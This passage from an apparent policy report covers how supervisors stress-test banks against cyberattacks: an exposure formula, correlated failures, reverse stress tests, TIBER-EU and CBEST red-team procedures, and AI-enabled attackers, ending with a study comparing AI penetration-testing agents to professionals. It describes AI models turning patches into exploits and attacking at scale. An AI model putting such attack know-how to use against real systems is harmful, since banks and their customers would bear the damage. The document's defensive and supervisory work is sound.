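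Attackers also react to defences. A criminal may choose a bank because it is slow to install patches, and can move to another once that bank improves. The probability of an attack therefore depends partly on the defences the supervisor is trying to test, whereas a bank's weak mortgages do not make a recession more likely. Past frequencies of attacks can become misleading as soon as banks act on the test results.

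Supervisors still require scenarios to be plausible, even without a historical record. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Stress Test of Operational Resilience* describes the second Danish test, which took 11 participants through an "extreme yet plausible" technology failure in the securities business. Supervisors cannot measure the plausibility of such a scenario by its distance from the historical average, but they can justify its severity by translating AI capability into numbers that banks already track, by varying how many banks fail together, or by starting from a failure and working back to its causes.

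### From capability to open exposures

A better hacking model affects a bank's daily work in two ways. Critical flaws come to light more often, and working exploits for them appear sooner. The bank's own patching speed determines how much this matters. An exposure is open when an exploit exists and the bank has not yet installed the patch. On average, the number of open exposures is

*E* = *a* × (*P* − *X*), or zero if *P* is less than *X*

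where *a* is the number of critical flaws arriving per day, *P* is the time to patch and *X* is the time to exploit, both in days from disclosure. If two flaws arrive each day and each stays open for five days, about ten are open at any time. The table shows the effect of a jump, using assumed figures.

| Case | Flaws per day | Days to patch | Days to exploit | Open exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
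| Before the jump | 2 | 15 | 10 | 10 |
| More flaws only | 4 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| Faster exploits only | 2 | 15 | 1 | 28 |
| More flaws and faster exploits | 4 | 15 | 1 | 56 |
| The same jump, with faster patching | 4 | 3.5 | 1 | 10 |

Doubling the number of flaws doubles the exposures, and faster exploits multiply them by 2.8, so the two changes together multiply exposures by 5.6. To return to ten exposures, the bank would have to patch in 3.5 days instead of 15, which is a much more useful target than general preparation for better AI.

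Under the formula, further progress in AI matters less once the time to exploit is already short. Cutting it from one day to zero raises exposures only from 56 to 60. After that, writing exploits faster adds no exposures, and the total depends on how many flaws arrive and how quickly the bank patches them. A designer can therefore set the time to exploit at zero without predicting the next model. The exception is a flaw that attackers find first. If they have an exploit 30 days before disclosure, *X* is −30 and the same bank has 180 open exposures, with no patch available for two-thirds of the time each one is open.

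The calculation assumes that the arrival rate stays steady long enough for the number of open flaws to stabilise, and that a patch is available on the day of disclosure. It also assumes that someone writes an exploit for every flaw counted, and that each flaw affects software the bank uses. Even an open exposure may not lead to a breach, because an attacker still has to find the bank and get past its other defences.

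Average patching times can also mislead. Suppose the bank in the first row patches half its flaws in 5 days and the other half in 25. The average is still 15 days, but the flaws patched in 5 days are never exposed and the rest are exposed for 15 days each, so the bank has 15 open exposures rather than 10. Supervisors should therefore ask for the spread of patching times, especially for old systems that are difficult to change.

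The assumption most likely to fail in a jump is that patching speed does not depend on the number of flaws. The European Systemic Risk Board notes that banks normally assess the risk of each flaw individually, which takes time and can create a bottleneck. If a bank can handle three critical flaws a day and four arrive each day, its backlog grows by 30 a month. The time to patch then keeps rising, and the formula no longer gives a stable answer. Supervisors should ask for the bank's maximum daily capacity as well as its usual speed.

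### What real figures can anchor

The closest published figures on patching come from the telecoms company Verizon, which studied more than 13,000 organisations, and cover flaws in the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. In 2025, the median time to fully patch one of these flaws was 43 days, up from 32 the year before, and organisations had fully fixed only 26% of them, down from 38%. The data predate the recent surge in AI-assisted research into flaws, as Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes, so slow patching was a problem before the jump.

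CyberScoop reports that the median organisation had to patch 11 such flaws a year, and the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the number rose by roughly half, which implies about 16 a year. If exploits already exist when the flaws become known and each flaw takes 43 days to patch, a typical organisation has about two exposures open at any time. The true average is probably higher, because the median patching time doesn't reflect how long the slowest repairs take.

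The two flaws a day in the table are therefore far too many for a typical organisation and closer to the worldwide rate. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) counted 495 newly exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, or 2.7 a day across all the software the security company tracks. A designer should start with the rate for the programs a bank runs, then raise it to reflect the jump in AI capability.

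Counting every published flaw would be a much larger error. Attackers exploited only about 1.4% of them, according to *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (VulnCheck, 2026), so the arrival rate would be about 70 times too high. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 published flaws that researchers had found with AI tools. This low share may partly reflect defenders finding and fixing flaws before attackers could use them, and it is weak evidence about what would happen if criminals had the better tools.

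Estimates of the time to exploit also differ. In the collection cited by Mayoral-Vilches, 54% of flaws in 2025 had an exploit on or before the day of disclosure. VulnCheck reports that attackers had already exploited 29% of the flaws in its sample by publication in 2025, and 23% in the first half of 2026. The two sources use different samples, and an exploit can exist before anyone attacks with it. A supervisor could reasonably run the test with each source's figures to see whether it reveals different weaknesses at the bank.

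Banks can install a supplier's patch only after the supplier delivers it. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each. The developers had published the corrected code but had not yet sent the update to users. If a supplier takes a week to deliver a fix that is already public, even a bank that installs it immediately takes seven days to patch. With four flaws a day and one day to exploit, the bank would have 24 open exposures and could not meet the 3.5-day target. The test would then have to examine what the bank can do without a patch, such as disconnecting the affected system.

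### How many banks fail together

Each exposure figure describes one bank, so a supervisor also has to decide how many banks lose a service at once. This depends heavily on what the banks share.

If ten banks each have a 5% chance of losing a critical service in a given year, and the losses are independent, the chance that five or more banks lose the service that year is the sum of 10!/(*k*!(10 − *k*)!) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(10 − *k*) for every *k* from 5 to 10. This is about 0.006%, or once in 16,000 years. If all the risk instead comes from one flaw in a program that every bank uses, either all ten lose the service or none does. The chance that at least five lose it is then 5%, nearly 800 times higher.

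Each bank's own risk and the average number of failures per year are the same in both cases, so a supervisor who examined the ten banks one at a time would find no difference.

Most real cases lie in between. In the next table, part of each bank's 5% risk comes from a shared flaw that disables all ten, and the rest is independent.

| Part of each bank's risk that is shared | Chance that five or more fail |
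|---|---|
| None | 0.006% |
| One-fifth | 1.0% |
| Half | 2.5% |
| All | 5.0% |

The chance of five or more failures rises roughly in proportion to the shared part of the risk, but sharing even one-fifth makes it more than 150 times higher than sharing none. If a stronger attacker doubled every bank's risk to 10% but the failures stayed independent, that chance would rise only to 0.16%. In this example, sharing a fifth of the risk matters more than doubling the attacker's success rate. This is encouraging for test designers, because they can investigate which suppliers banks share, but nobody can reliably predict an attacker's success.

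The European Systemic Risk Board notes that the financial system's stability relies on attacks rarely succeeding and seldom overlapping. A sudden jump in access to AI capabilities threatens both conditions.

The 5% is still an assumption, and no historical record supports it for a new kind of attacker. The example also unrealistically assumes that the shared flaw disables all ten banks that use the program. Banks set up the same program differently and patch it on different days, so a real flaw might disable only six. A supervisor can avoid relying on any single probability by running the scenario with one, three, six and ten banks down and noting when recovery plans stop working. If the plans work with three banks down but not with six, the supervisor can then check which programs at least six banks share.

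### Starting from the failure

The purpose of a reverse stress test is to find such a breaking point. The supervisor chooses the damage, rather than the scenario as in an ordinary test, and the bank works out what could cause it. The bank then asks how credible each cause is, which warning signs it would see, and what it could change to make the failure less likely.

Economists have developed mathematical versions of reverse stress testing. Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024), in *Stress testing with multiple scenarios*, test the banking sector against many plausible economic scenarios and search for reverse stress scenarios among them. In the more general procedure described in *Reverse sensitivity testing*, the analyst specifies a worse result, finds the probability distribution that would produce it with the smallest departure from a baseline, and checks which inputs had to change most.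 Both approaches need a model of what normally happens, so they have the same difficulty with an attacker who has no record. A reverse test can avoid this difficulty only if the bank reasons backwards through its own operations instead of through historical probabilities.

In 2026, the ECB ran a large reverse stress test on geopolitical risk. ECB Banking Supervision's *Supervisory priorities 2026-28* had described the likelihood of extreme events as unprecedentedly high, without giving a number. Geopolitical events resemble AI jumps because past data are little help in estimating the odds of the next one, and it could affect a bank through many channels.

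The ECB told 110 banks to assume that their CET1 ratio, which compares their best-quality capital with their risk-weighted assets, had fallen by at least three percentage points. Each bank had to write the geopolitical scenario most relevant to its business that would cause such a fall. Banks could assume that central banks would change interest rates, but not that governments would provide new support.

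ECB Banking Supervision's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026) bases its 300-point target on historical losses. In EU banking sectors that lost capital in a given year over the past 15 to 20 years, the median loss was around 225 to 250 points. The ECB wanted a target somewhat worse than that but not extreme, and about a fifth of the banks chose an even higher one. The ECB could therefore use the historical record to set the size of the loss while leaving the cause open. Cyber supervisors could do the same with a payments deadline, which exists whether or not anyone can predict the attack.

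Banks wrote very different scenarios. Common triggers included military conflict, broken supply chains, sanctions and cyberattacks. About a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East. Most banks sensibly explained how these events would cause losses, usually through unpaid loans or lower interest income.

Some banks' scenarios had no clear connection to their most vulnerable loans. Several banks projected a large loss of capital but little pressure on their cash, although the two tend to occur together in a crisis. Many relied on the same remedies: 59% would cut dividends or other payouts, and 40% would sell portfolios or other assets. An asset sale that would work for one bank may fail if dozens try it in the same month.

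As with the 2024 cyber test, weaknesses found in the exercise could affect a bank's binding capital requirement but not the ECB's additional guidance. The exercise limited the extra work for banks by replacing a reverse test they would otherwise have had to provide themselves.

Eighty-six banks named cyberattacks among the operational disruptions that could accompany their scenario, and 57 ranked them first, but these disruptions did not count towards the 300 points. The results are therefore good evidence that a supervisor can run a reverse test with more than a hundred banks, but not that those banks can trace a failed service back to a cyberattack.

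### Working back from a missed payments deadline

A cyber version could start from the British impact tolerance for payments. Failure would mean that a bank has not made all the critical payments due that day by 18:00. In this example, the bank has 1,500 such payments to make. After an attack on its payment system, it needs eight hours to rebuild the system, three to check the data and two to persuade other firms that it is safe to reconnect.

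The normal system returns 13 hours after staff discover the outage, so if they discover it after 05:00, the bank will miss the deadline unless it has another way to pay. If they discover it at 08:00, the system returns at 21:00.

The bank's alternative is an emergency channel that it shares with other banks. It can process 600 payments an hour in total, and at most 200 for any one bank. If no other bank were using the channel, the bank would need 7.5 hours to make its critical payments, so it has to start by 10:30. Managers therefore have two and a half hours after the discovery to understand the problem and decide to switch.

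Suppose they decide by 10:00, leaving eight hours. The table shows what happens if other banks of the same size need the channel at the same time.

| Banks using the channel | Payments per hour for each bank | Payments each bank could make by 18:00 | Critical payments missed by each bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 1,600 | None |
| 3 | 200 | 1,600 | None |
| 4 | 150 | 1,200 | 300 |
| 6 | 100 | 800 | 700 |

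The bank misses the deadline if its managers take until after 10:30 to switch, even if no other bank is in trouble. It also misses the deadline if they switch promptly but at least three other banks have the same problem. The attack could also affect the emergency channel, for example if the bank takes its payment instructions from the same corrupted database.

The bank needs to consider what could cause these conditions only at this stage. One flaw in a payment program that four banks use would be enough, and so would a faulty update with no attacker. To find the steps between one firm's outage and a wider crisis, the bank and its supervisor could use an ESRB model of how cyber incidents spread, which also works for other operational failures. They consider AI last, as a reason some causes may have become more likely. An AI model that quickly turns a patch into an exploit makes it easier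 to attack four banks on the same morning, but it does not change the number at which the channel becomes too slow.

The results suggest possible repairs. If the bank cut its rebuilding time from eight hours to five, it would still miss the deadline after an outage discovered at 08:00, because the full recovery would take ten hours and end at 18:00 at the earliest, leaving no time to send anything. Allowing staff to switch without waiting for senior managers might do more for less money. The operator could also increase the channel's capacity, or the banks could agree in advance which payments go first.

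### What the bank does not think of

The main advantage of a reverse test here is that it needs no AI forecast. In the example, the 10:30 limit and the four-bank threshold would be the same whether the cause was a criminal with an old model, a state with the newest one or a careless software supplier. A supervisor only has to convince the bank's board that four banks could plausibly lose their payment systems on the same day, not that a particular capability jump will happen.

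The corresponding weakness of a reverse test is that the bank finds only the causes it thinks of. Breuer and colleagues warned that hand-picked scenarios can create an illusion of safety by missing an equally plausible danger, and the scenarios in a reverse test are also hand-picked unless a computer searches for them. A bank may work carefully back from the missed deadline to a ransomware attack and never consider that its main and emergency channels depend on the same identity system.

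In the ECB's exercise, banks could list up to five types of operational disruption, yet only 44 of the 110 named a failure at an outside supplier. Some of the other 66 may have had good reasons to leave it out, because the list had to fit their geopolitical scenario. But all large banks depend on suppliers, so a supervisor would want to know whether these banks had dismissed the risk or had not thought of it.

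Banks may also prefer a reassuring answer. A bank that reports it could fail only if six defences broke on the same day may be very safe, or may have overlooked an easier way to fail. The ECB faced the same ambiguity when some banks could reach the capital loss only with statistically implausible economic shocks. It noted that this could mean either low risk or a stress-testing model that was not sensitive enough.

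Supervisors can make up for some of this by giving many banks the same failure scenario and comparing their answers. If one bank finds that the failure of a shared identity system would disable both its payment channels, the supervisor can ask the others to check for the same weakness without naming that bank. Supervisors can also supply facts that no single bank has, such as how many competitors plan to use the same emergency channel. In the example, the bank could have calculated all its own recovery times correctly and still have missed the four-bank threshold.

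A reverse test also gives no probability, so it isn't enough to determine how much a bank should spend on prevention. But a supervisor can ask which route to failure requires the fewest things to go wrong, and whether each of them has already happened somewhere. One piece of software has caused an outage at many firms, attackers have exploited vulnerabilities on the day they were disclosed, and managers have taken too long to decide. A scenario that combines these events has no precedent, but a bank would find it hard to dismiss as implausible.

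## Threat-led penetration testing, step by step

In a reverse stress test, a bank finds only the causes of failure that its staff think of. A threat-led penetration test (TLPT) can reveal others, because specialists attack the bank's live systems and take whatever route works. It also tests how well the bank keeps out and detects attackers, which cyber stress tests do not.

In the EU, DORA requires certain firms to undergo these tests, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) sets out how to run them. The regulation follows TIBER-EU, a method dating from 2018. The current handbook, the ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), is not binding, but a firm that follows it should meet most of the legal requirements.

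The United Kingdom's programme, CBEST, is older and had its tenth anniversary in 2024, according to the Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024). It is also less prescriptive. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* reports that British regulators regard it as a guiding framework rather than a detailed method.

### Which firms take part, and how often

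The EU rules require a test from these firms:

- banks that authorities have identified as important to the global, EU or national financial system, and other banks in the same groups
- payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years
- electronic-money companies above the same threshold, or with more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding
- central securities depositories, which keep records of who owns securities, and central counterparties, which guarantee trades between buyers and sellers
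- the largest trading venues and insurers

An authority can exempt a firm on this list if its importance or technology risk does not justify a test. It can also add a firm that is not on the list, such as a crypto company.

Under DORA, firms must complete a test at least every three years. The ECB is responsible for testing the large banks it supervises and can change the frequency, according to its *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025). A voluntary extra test does not postpone a bank's next compulsory one.

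UK regulators require CBEST only from firms that matter to the whole financial system. The Bank of England offers other firms a lighter version, STAR-FS, which they run largely by themselves.

A test usually covers one firm, but several firms that use the same outside technology supplier can hold a pooled test, in which at least one scenario must involve the supplier's systems. Pooled tests are the closest a TLPT comes to testing a shared dependency, but the ECB expects to use them for large banks only in exceptional cases, when a bank proposes one and the supplier is willing to take part.

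### The people who know

The test begins when the authority notifies the bank. The bank appoints a control team, a small group of senior staff and experts who manage the test. Outside this team, only the bank's top management, the hired specialists and the authority know about the test. They refer to the bank by a code name.

The employees who defend the bank's systems, known as the blue team, must not know about the test, because they would be more alert than on an ordinary day. If they find out, the authority can refuse to recognise the test.

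At least one member of the control team has to hear about security incidents as they escalate. If the blue team detects the attack and is about to call the police, that person can stop the call without telling everyone involved why.

The authority assigns a test manager and a deputy, who approve the main documents and follow each stage. The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let these people supervise the same bank during the test. A bank might otherwise be reluctant to show its weaknesses to someone who could penalise it for them. The separation is only partial, because the bank's regular supervisors receive the results later.

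The bank hires an outside company to gather threat intelligence and a red team to carry out the attack. The leader of an external red team needs at least five years' experience, and at least two other testers need two years each. These requirements exist because a careless tester could bring down a live payment system. Large banks under ECB supervision must use external testers. Other firms may use their own employees if the authority agrees, but must use external testers for every third test.

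For CBEST, British firms hire companies accredited by CREST, an industry body. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) urges the firms to change provider between tests so that they face different methods, and warns that regulators will ask why if they do not.

### Choosing what to attack

The bank must submit a scope document, approved by its top management, within six months of the notification. The document lists all the bank's critical or important functions, such as taking deposits or making payments, and explains why any are outside the test. The ECB suggests at most about ten functions per bank.

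The bank chooses which functions to test by considering how much other firms depend on each one and whether another provider could take it over. CBEST uses the bank's important business services, the same ones for which British firms set impact tolerances.

For each system in scope, the control team sets at least one flag, a specific objective for the red team. For a bank's payment service, one flag might be to gain the ability to change the account number in a payment instruction, without sending any money. The red team may start anywhere in the bank's technology, including a system unrelated to payments, because a real attacker would do the same.

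### From threat intelligence to a scenario

The intelligence company then spends about four to six weeks working out who might attack the bank and how. It looks for anything an attacker could use, such as leaked passwords, vulnerable software, revealing social media posts by employees, and data for sale on the dark web. It must do this without alerting the blue team.

Some authorities provide an overview of threats to the national financial sector as a starting point. The *ART threat intelligence guide* from DNB, the Dutch central bank, warns against using the sample scenarios in the bank's overview without modifying or expanding them.

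The company next identifies likely attackers and ranks them by intent and capability. It has to give evidence for each choice and explain why it left others out. It then matches each attacker to the functions in scope. The table adapts an example from the ECB's *TIBER-EU Targeted Threat Intelligence Report Guidance* (2025).

| Attacker | Aim in asset management | Aim in payments | Aim in personal data |
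|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group A | Steal money | Make fraudulent transfers | Steal and sell data |
| Criminal group B | Steal money or market-sensitive information | Steal money | Steal and sell data |
| State-backed group | Steal confidential information | None identified | Monitor opponents |

A state-backed group with no interest in payments today could become interested in them. In another of the guidance's examples, such a group has shut down a neighbouring country's payment processor for two weeks. Its government then orders it to look for ways into other European payment firms, in case tensions rise further. The scenario now has an attacker, a motive and a target, all based on events that have already happened in the example.

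The company describes how the attack would proceed using the terms of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. The catalogue has three levels. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at a given stage, a technique is a general way of achieving it, and a procedure is how a particular group or piece of malicious software has done so. In an example from the ECB guidance, the tactic is exfiltration (getting data out of the bank), the technique is automated exfiltration, and one procedure is the method used by USBStealer, a program that copies files to removable drives.

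ATT&CK's common vocabulary lets the bank check afterwards which techniques its defenders noticed. But the catalogue covers only behaviour that people have already observed, so an entirely new kind of attack would have no entry. A capability jump that only makes known techniques faster or cheaper still fits the catalogue, but testers couldn't use it to work out how much faster to go.

The head of the control team selects at least three scenarios from the company's proposals, after hearing from the test manager and the red team about what is feasible. Together, the scenarios must cover a loss of service, corrupted data and stolen confidential information. The company writes them up in a threat intelligence report, which the authority must approve.

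### The scenario that may look ahead

The EU rules allow one of the selected scenarios to depart from current threat intelligence. According to the European Commission, it may concern a "forward-looking and potentially fictive threat" that is valuable given how threats to the firm are likely to develop. TIBER-EU calls this scenario X. It can involve methods that experts expect but nobody has yet seen, or a mixture of physical and digital attacks. If the bank has not chosen a scenario X at the start, the parties can agree during the attack to turn an existing scenario into one.

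A test designer can therefore include a capability jump under the existing rules, without evidence that any known group has the new ability. This is optional, though, and a bank can base all its scenarios on familiar attackers. A bank that selects more than three scenarios can still include only one such scenario. CBEST requires scenarios that intelligence specialists consider plausible and severe, and the Bank of England says the simulated attacks are based on current threats.

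There are good reasons to limit speculation, since an attack on live systems is expensive and risky, and a bank's board will find it harder to dismiss a weakness that a known criminal group could use tomorrow. The disadvantage is that evidence of a new kind of attacker may emerge only after the first successful attacks. Making one scenario in three forward-looking seems a reasonable compromise when change is gradual, but it is less convincing when experts already expect the next jump in AI capability.

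Scenario X can describe an attacker with any ability, but the red team has to carry out the attack with the tools and skills it has.

### At least twelve weeks of attack

The red team takes two to three weeks to turn the intelligence report into a detailed plan. The plan covers how the testers will get in, move through the bank's systems, reach the flags and get out, and which methods are off limits. Testers may deceive employees, but they may not threaten or bribe them or deliberately interrupt a critical service. The control team and the authority must both approve the plan.

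The attack itself must last at least 12 weeks. The testers need this time partly because they are trying not to be noticed. If one route fails, they are expected to depart from the plan and find another, as a skilled attacker would. They report to the control team and the test manager at least once a week.

If an employee detects the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue without revealing the test. It can also pause the attack if live systems are in danger. When the testers find a critical flaw, the bank can start repairing it without waiting for the final report.

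If a test can no longer continue in secret, the red and blue teams can, as a last resort and with the authority's approval, work together for the remaining time. This is called purple teaming. In one version, the defenders catch the testers and then release them to carry on. Weeks of purple teaming count towards the 12-week minimum, so a reported 12-week attack may not have been secret throughout.

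### Help when a defence holds

Unlike a real attacker, who may spend months studying a bank, the red team has limited time and has to obey the law. If it cannot get past a defence, the control team can give it a leg-up, such as information about a system or access to the internal network, so that the rest of the test can go ahead. The test manager also has to approve the leg-up, and the report has to record it. The ECB advises against leg-ups that hand over a flag directly or switch off a security control.

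Suppose employees at the imagined bank ignore three weeks of deceptive emails. The control team then gives the testers an ordinary employee's laptop and account. The testers find an administrator's password in a shared folder and use it to reach the payment system. The bank has learned that an intruder with one employee's access could change payments, but not how likely an intruder is to get that access. The employees' caution is a good sign, but a criminal could have kept trying for six months or paid someone for the password.

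The result therefore means little without the list of leg-ups. A bank whose red team reached every flag with five leg-ups may be stronger than one whose red team reached only half the flags with none.

A leg-up can also make up for an ability that the testers lack. If scenario X assumes that an attacker can exploit an undiscovered flaw in the bank's remote-access software, the control team can grant the testers the access that the flaw would provide. The bank still learns whether it would notice the intruder and how far the intruder would get. A leg-up works well for testing the depth of an attack, but it does not reproduce the attack's speed, because human testers still have to carry out the remaining steps.

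### The replay, the repairs and the certificate

After the attack, the control team tells the blue team that a test has taken place. The red team has four weeks to write a report on the routes it tried, the flags it reached and any leg-ups it received. The blue team then writes its own report, listing what it detected at each step of the attack, with the supporting log entries.

Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the two teams go through it together, step by step, in an exercise called the replay. They can then learn why a defence failed, which the red team often cannot tell from outside. In the imagined bank, the log might show that the software raised an alarm when the testers used the administrator's password, but that the alarm was one of hundreds that day and nobody opened it. The bank would then need better filtering of its alarms rather than another detection tool.

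The teams also hold a purple-teaming exercise, which can cover questions the attack left open. They might try a route the testers had no time for, or discuss what would have happened if the defenders had disconnected a system earlier.

The ECB prefers the red team to leave its hidden access and other traces in place until these exercises are over, so that both teams can examine and learn from them. But this can leave a prepared way into the bank for up to ten weeks after the attack, and the control team has to weigh that risk against the value of the evidence.

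The authority checks both reports. The bank then has eight weeks to submit a summary and a remediation plan. For each weakness, the plan gives the cause, the proposed repair, the person or department responsible and an expected completion date. The regulation sets no common deadline for finishing the repairs. At the large banks, the ECB's regular supervisors assess the plan and follow it up.

Finally, the authority issues an attestation, a certificate that the bank carried out the test according to the rules. It gives the dates, the functions in scope and the length of the attack, and other EU authorities can rely on it instead of asking for their own test. It does not have to state whether the red team reached any flags, so a bank that did badly can still receive one.

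| Stage | Time in the EU process |
|---|---|
| Preparation, including scope and hiring | Up to 6 months |
| Threat intelligence | About 4 to 6 weeks |
| Attack plan | About 2 to 3 weeks |
| Attack | At least 12 weeks |
| Reports, replay and purple teaming | Up to 10 weeks |
| Authority's check of the reports | No fixed limit |
| Summary and remediation plan | Up to 8 weeks |

A bank that uses all the time allowed for preparation and reporting but runs the shortest permitted attack needs 14 to 15 months, plus time for the authority's check. CBEST follows a similar process in four phases: initiation, threat intelligence, penetration testing and closure.

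### What the tests have found

The best public evidence comes from Britain, where regulators publish a summary of CBEST findings each year. The Bank of England report for 2025 draws on 13 tests of banks, insurers, asset managers and market infrastructures. Testers mostly exploited basic weaknesses.

| Area | Weaknesses that testers exploited |
|---|---|
| Systems and data | Missing patches, inconsistent settings, poorly encrypted data |
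| Passwords and access | Weak passwords, passwords stored as readable text, accounts with too many permissions |
| Detection | Badly adjusted alarms, too little inspection of network traffic |
| Network design | Too little separation between critical systems and the rest |
| Staff | Responses to deceptive messages, passwords in spreadsheets, help desks that did not check callers' identities |

The most common scenarios involved a compromised supplier, deceived employees or a malicious insider. The simulated attackers were usually highly capable states, organised criminals or insiders.

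The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023) had already reported such weaknesses, saying that its findings "again" showed the importance of basic security practices. The regulators suspect that firms often fix the specific fault but not its cause. A firm might delete one spreadsheet of passwords without giving employees a safer place to keep them. It is also possible that different firms take part each year and have the same problems. The regulators do not name the firms, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

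The 2025 report also counts 469 successful tactics, about 36 per test. The regulators did not publish the number of failed attempts, so nobody can calculate a success rate. They also did not say how many flags the testers reached, how many leg-ups they needed or how long defenders took to notice them. Those figures would reveal far more about the firms' resilience than the count of successful tactics.

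Firms also rated their own ability to gather and use threat intelligence. On average they exceeded their targets in every area, but self-assessments are weak evidence. They scored lowest on planning what intelligence they need, which suggests that some firms collect a lot of information without a clear use for it.

The sample is small, with only 13 tests, all from before the jump of April 2026. Regulators choose firms for their importance, so the results may not apply to smaller ones. The tests also tend to find simple weaknesses, because a red team that can log in with a password from a spreadsheet has no reason to spend weeks looking for an unknown flaw. The results are strong evidence that important firms still have easy ways in, but they provide little evidence of how those firms would cope with a sophisticated attack if the easy ways in were closed.

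Even so, the findings support the supervisors' view that firms should implement existing rules faster. Removing exposed passwords, for example, would help against both human attackers and AI models.

European results are harder to find, and there appears to be no public EU-wide total of tests or findings. Under TIBER-EU, national authorities analyse their tests and pass common findings to "relevant stakeholders". They may also share anonymous lessons with a centre at the ECB. The ECB describes the tests as snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments.

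### Why the United States prefers tabletop exercises

American regulators have no direct equivalent of CBEST. Instead, they examine how banks manage cyber risk and encourage tabletop exercises. The Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together the main US financial regulators, has endorsed these exercises as a way to assess crisis preparedness, American Banker reports. The Treasury has also helped organise them for small banks.

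One reason to use tabletop exercises is that they keep the demands on small banks proportionate. Michelle Bowman, a governor of the Federal Reserve, told Congress in December 2025 that regulators should stop imposing expectations designed for the largest banks on smaller and simpler ones. She wanted supervisors to concentrate on material risks. A small bank can hold a tabletop exercise in a day, without hiring a red team or endangering its live systems. The exercise can also include many firms at once and test decisions that a red team never reaches, such as whether to disconnect from a payment system.

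The argument for live tests is that people in a meeting can discuss only the weaknesses they know about. Executives at the imagined bank could have spent a day on a simulated payments crisis without learning that an administrator's password was in a shared folder, and they would probably have assumed that someone would respond to the alarm.

Bowman's point is a better argument for sparing small banks than large ones. CBEST and the EU rules already apply mainly to firms whose failure would hurt others, so a regulator could agree with her and still require live tests from the biggest American banks. But proportionality leaves a gap in an access jump, because once many criminals have the same tools, they can attack hundreds of small banks that no red team has tested. A lighter live test such as STAR-FS could cover some of that gap, if enough small firms could afford one and enough qualified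 testers were available.

The published evidence is not enough to tell whether British or American banks are safer, because British regulators keep individual results secret and American regulators do not run comparable tests. The basic weaknesses found in Britain are not evidence that British banks are worse, since a regulator that does not use red teams has fewer chances to find weaknesses such as a password stored in a spreadsheet.

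## Testing banks against AI-enabled attackers

The British red teams got in by exploiting weak passwords and missing patches, so their results provide little evidence of how the same firms would cope with an attacker who has just gained a much stronger AI model. A penetration test can partly imitate that attacker if the bank gives the testers the access a better model would have obtained, or if the testers use a model of their own. But a small team on a live network would find it much harder to match the attacker's speed and the number of things it can try at once.

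### What a human red team leaves out

Threat intelligence describes what known groups have already done, so it goes out of date when their tools improve. Crisanto and colleagues describe an Anthropic study of 832 accounts it banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic rated 33% of the attackers as medium or high risk in the first six months and 56% in the next six. Anthropic may have become better at catching serious attackers, so the true change is uncertain. Still, a profile based on the first six months could have been too mild by the end of the period, all of which came before Mythos Preview.

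The ATT&CK catalogue covers the individual steps of AI-assisted attacks quite well, since Anthropic matched 13,873 actions in such attacks to 482 techniques in the catalogue. It has no entry for an AI agent that chooses its own targets or runs the whole operation, even though the European Systemic Risk Board notes that attackers can link agents in a pipeline that needs no human intervention. Suppose a person attacks a bank over six weeks and an agent uses the same twelve techniques in one afternoon. A report that lists only which techniques the defenders noticed would describe the two attacks identically, so testers would also have to record the time between steps and how many attempts ran in parallel.

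Human testers are already slower than criminals. Crisanto and colleagues cite figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that criminals in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to another. Suppose a bank's staff open an alarm after 20 minutes and need another 25 to disconnect the computer. They would stop a red team that takes two days to make this move, but the average criminal would already have reached another computer.

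A red team also tries only a few routes, and the bank then closes the ones that worked. Closing them helps less against an attacker who can try many routes. Suppose ten of 200 possible routes into a bank work, and the bank closes the three that the red team finds. The table shows the chance that a later attacker who picks routes at random finds at least one of the seven that still work.

| Working routes left | Attacker tries 5 routes | Attacker tries 100 routes |
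|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23% | 99.9% |
| 7 | 16% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 2.5% | 50% |

The three repairs cut the first attacker's chances by more than a quarter but hardly affect the second's. To protect itself against the second attacker, the bank has to fix the common cause of the weaknesses, such as a slow patching process, instead of the three examples in the report.

Real attackers do not choose routes at random, and each extra route they try gives defenders another chance to detect them. If defenders had a 3% chance of catching and stopping an attacker at each attempt, the attacker would complete five attempts without being stopped 86% of the time, but a hundred attempts only 5% of the time. Good detection is therefore more valuable against an attacker who tries every route, although an outside attacker may be able to start again from another address after being blocked. A test with five careful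 attempts provides little evidence about how well detection works over many attempts or whether a blocked attacker can start again.

### AI agents against professional testers

A red team can work faster and cover more ground if AI does some of the work. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested ten professionals and several AI agents on the live computer science networks of a large research university. The networks had about 8,000 computers and other devices, and each professional received an account with a student's permissions.

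The professionals earned $2,000 each and agreed to work for at least ten hours. The researchers also tested their own agent system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model divides the work among other AI agents and sends their findings to a module that checks them. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers counted only the first ten.

The researchers scored each flaw for its severity (*W*, from 1 to 8), how hard it was to detect (*D*) and how hard it was to exploit (*E*). A tester who exploited the flaw received *W* + *D* + *E* points, and one who only confirmed that it existed received *W* + *D* − 0.2*E*. This scoring rewards difficult work, whereas an ordinary penetration test tends to favour easy ways in.

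| Tester | Flaws reported | Share valid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
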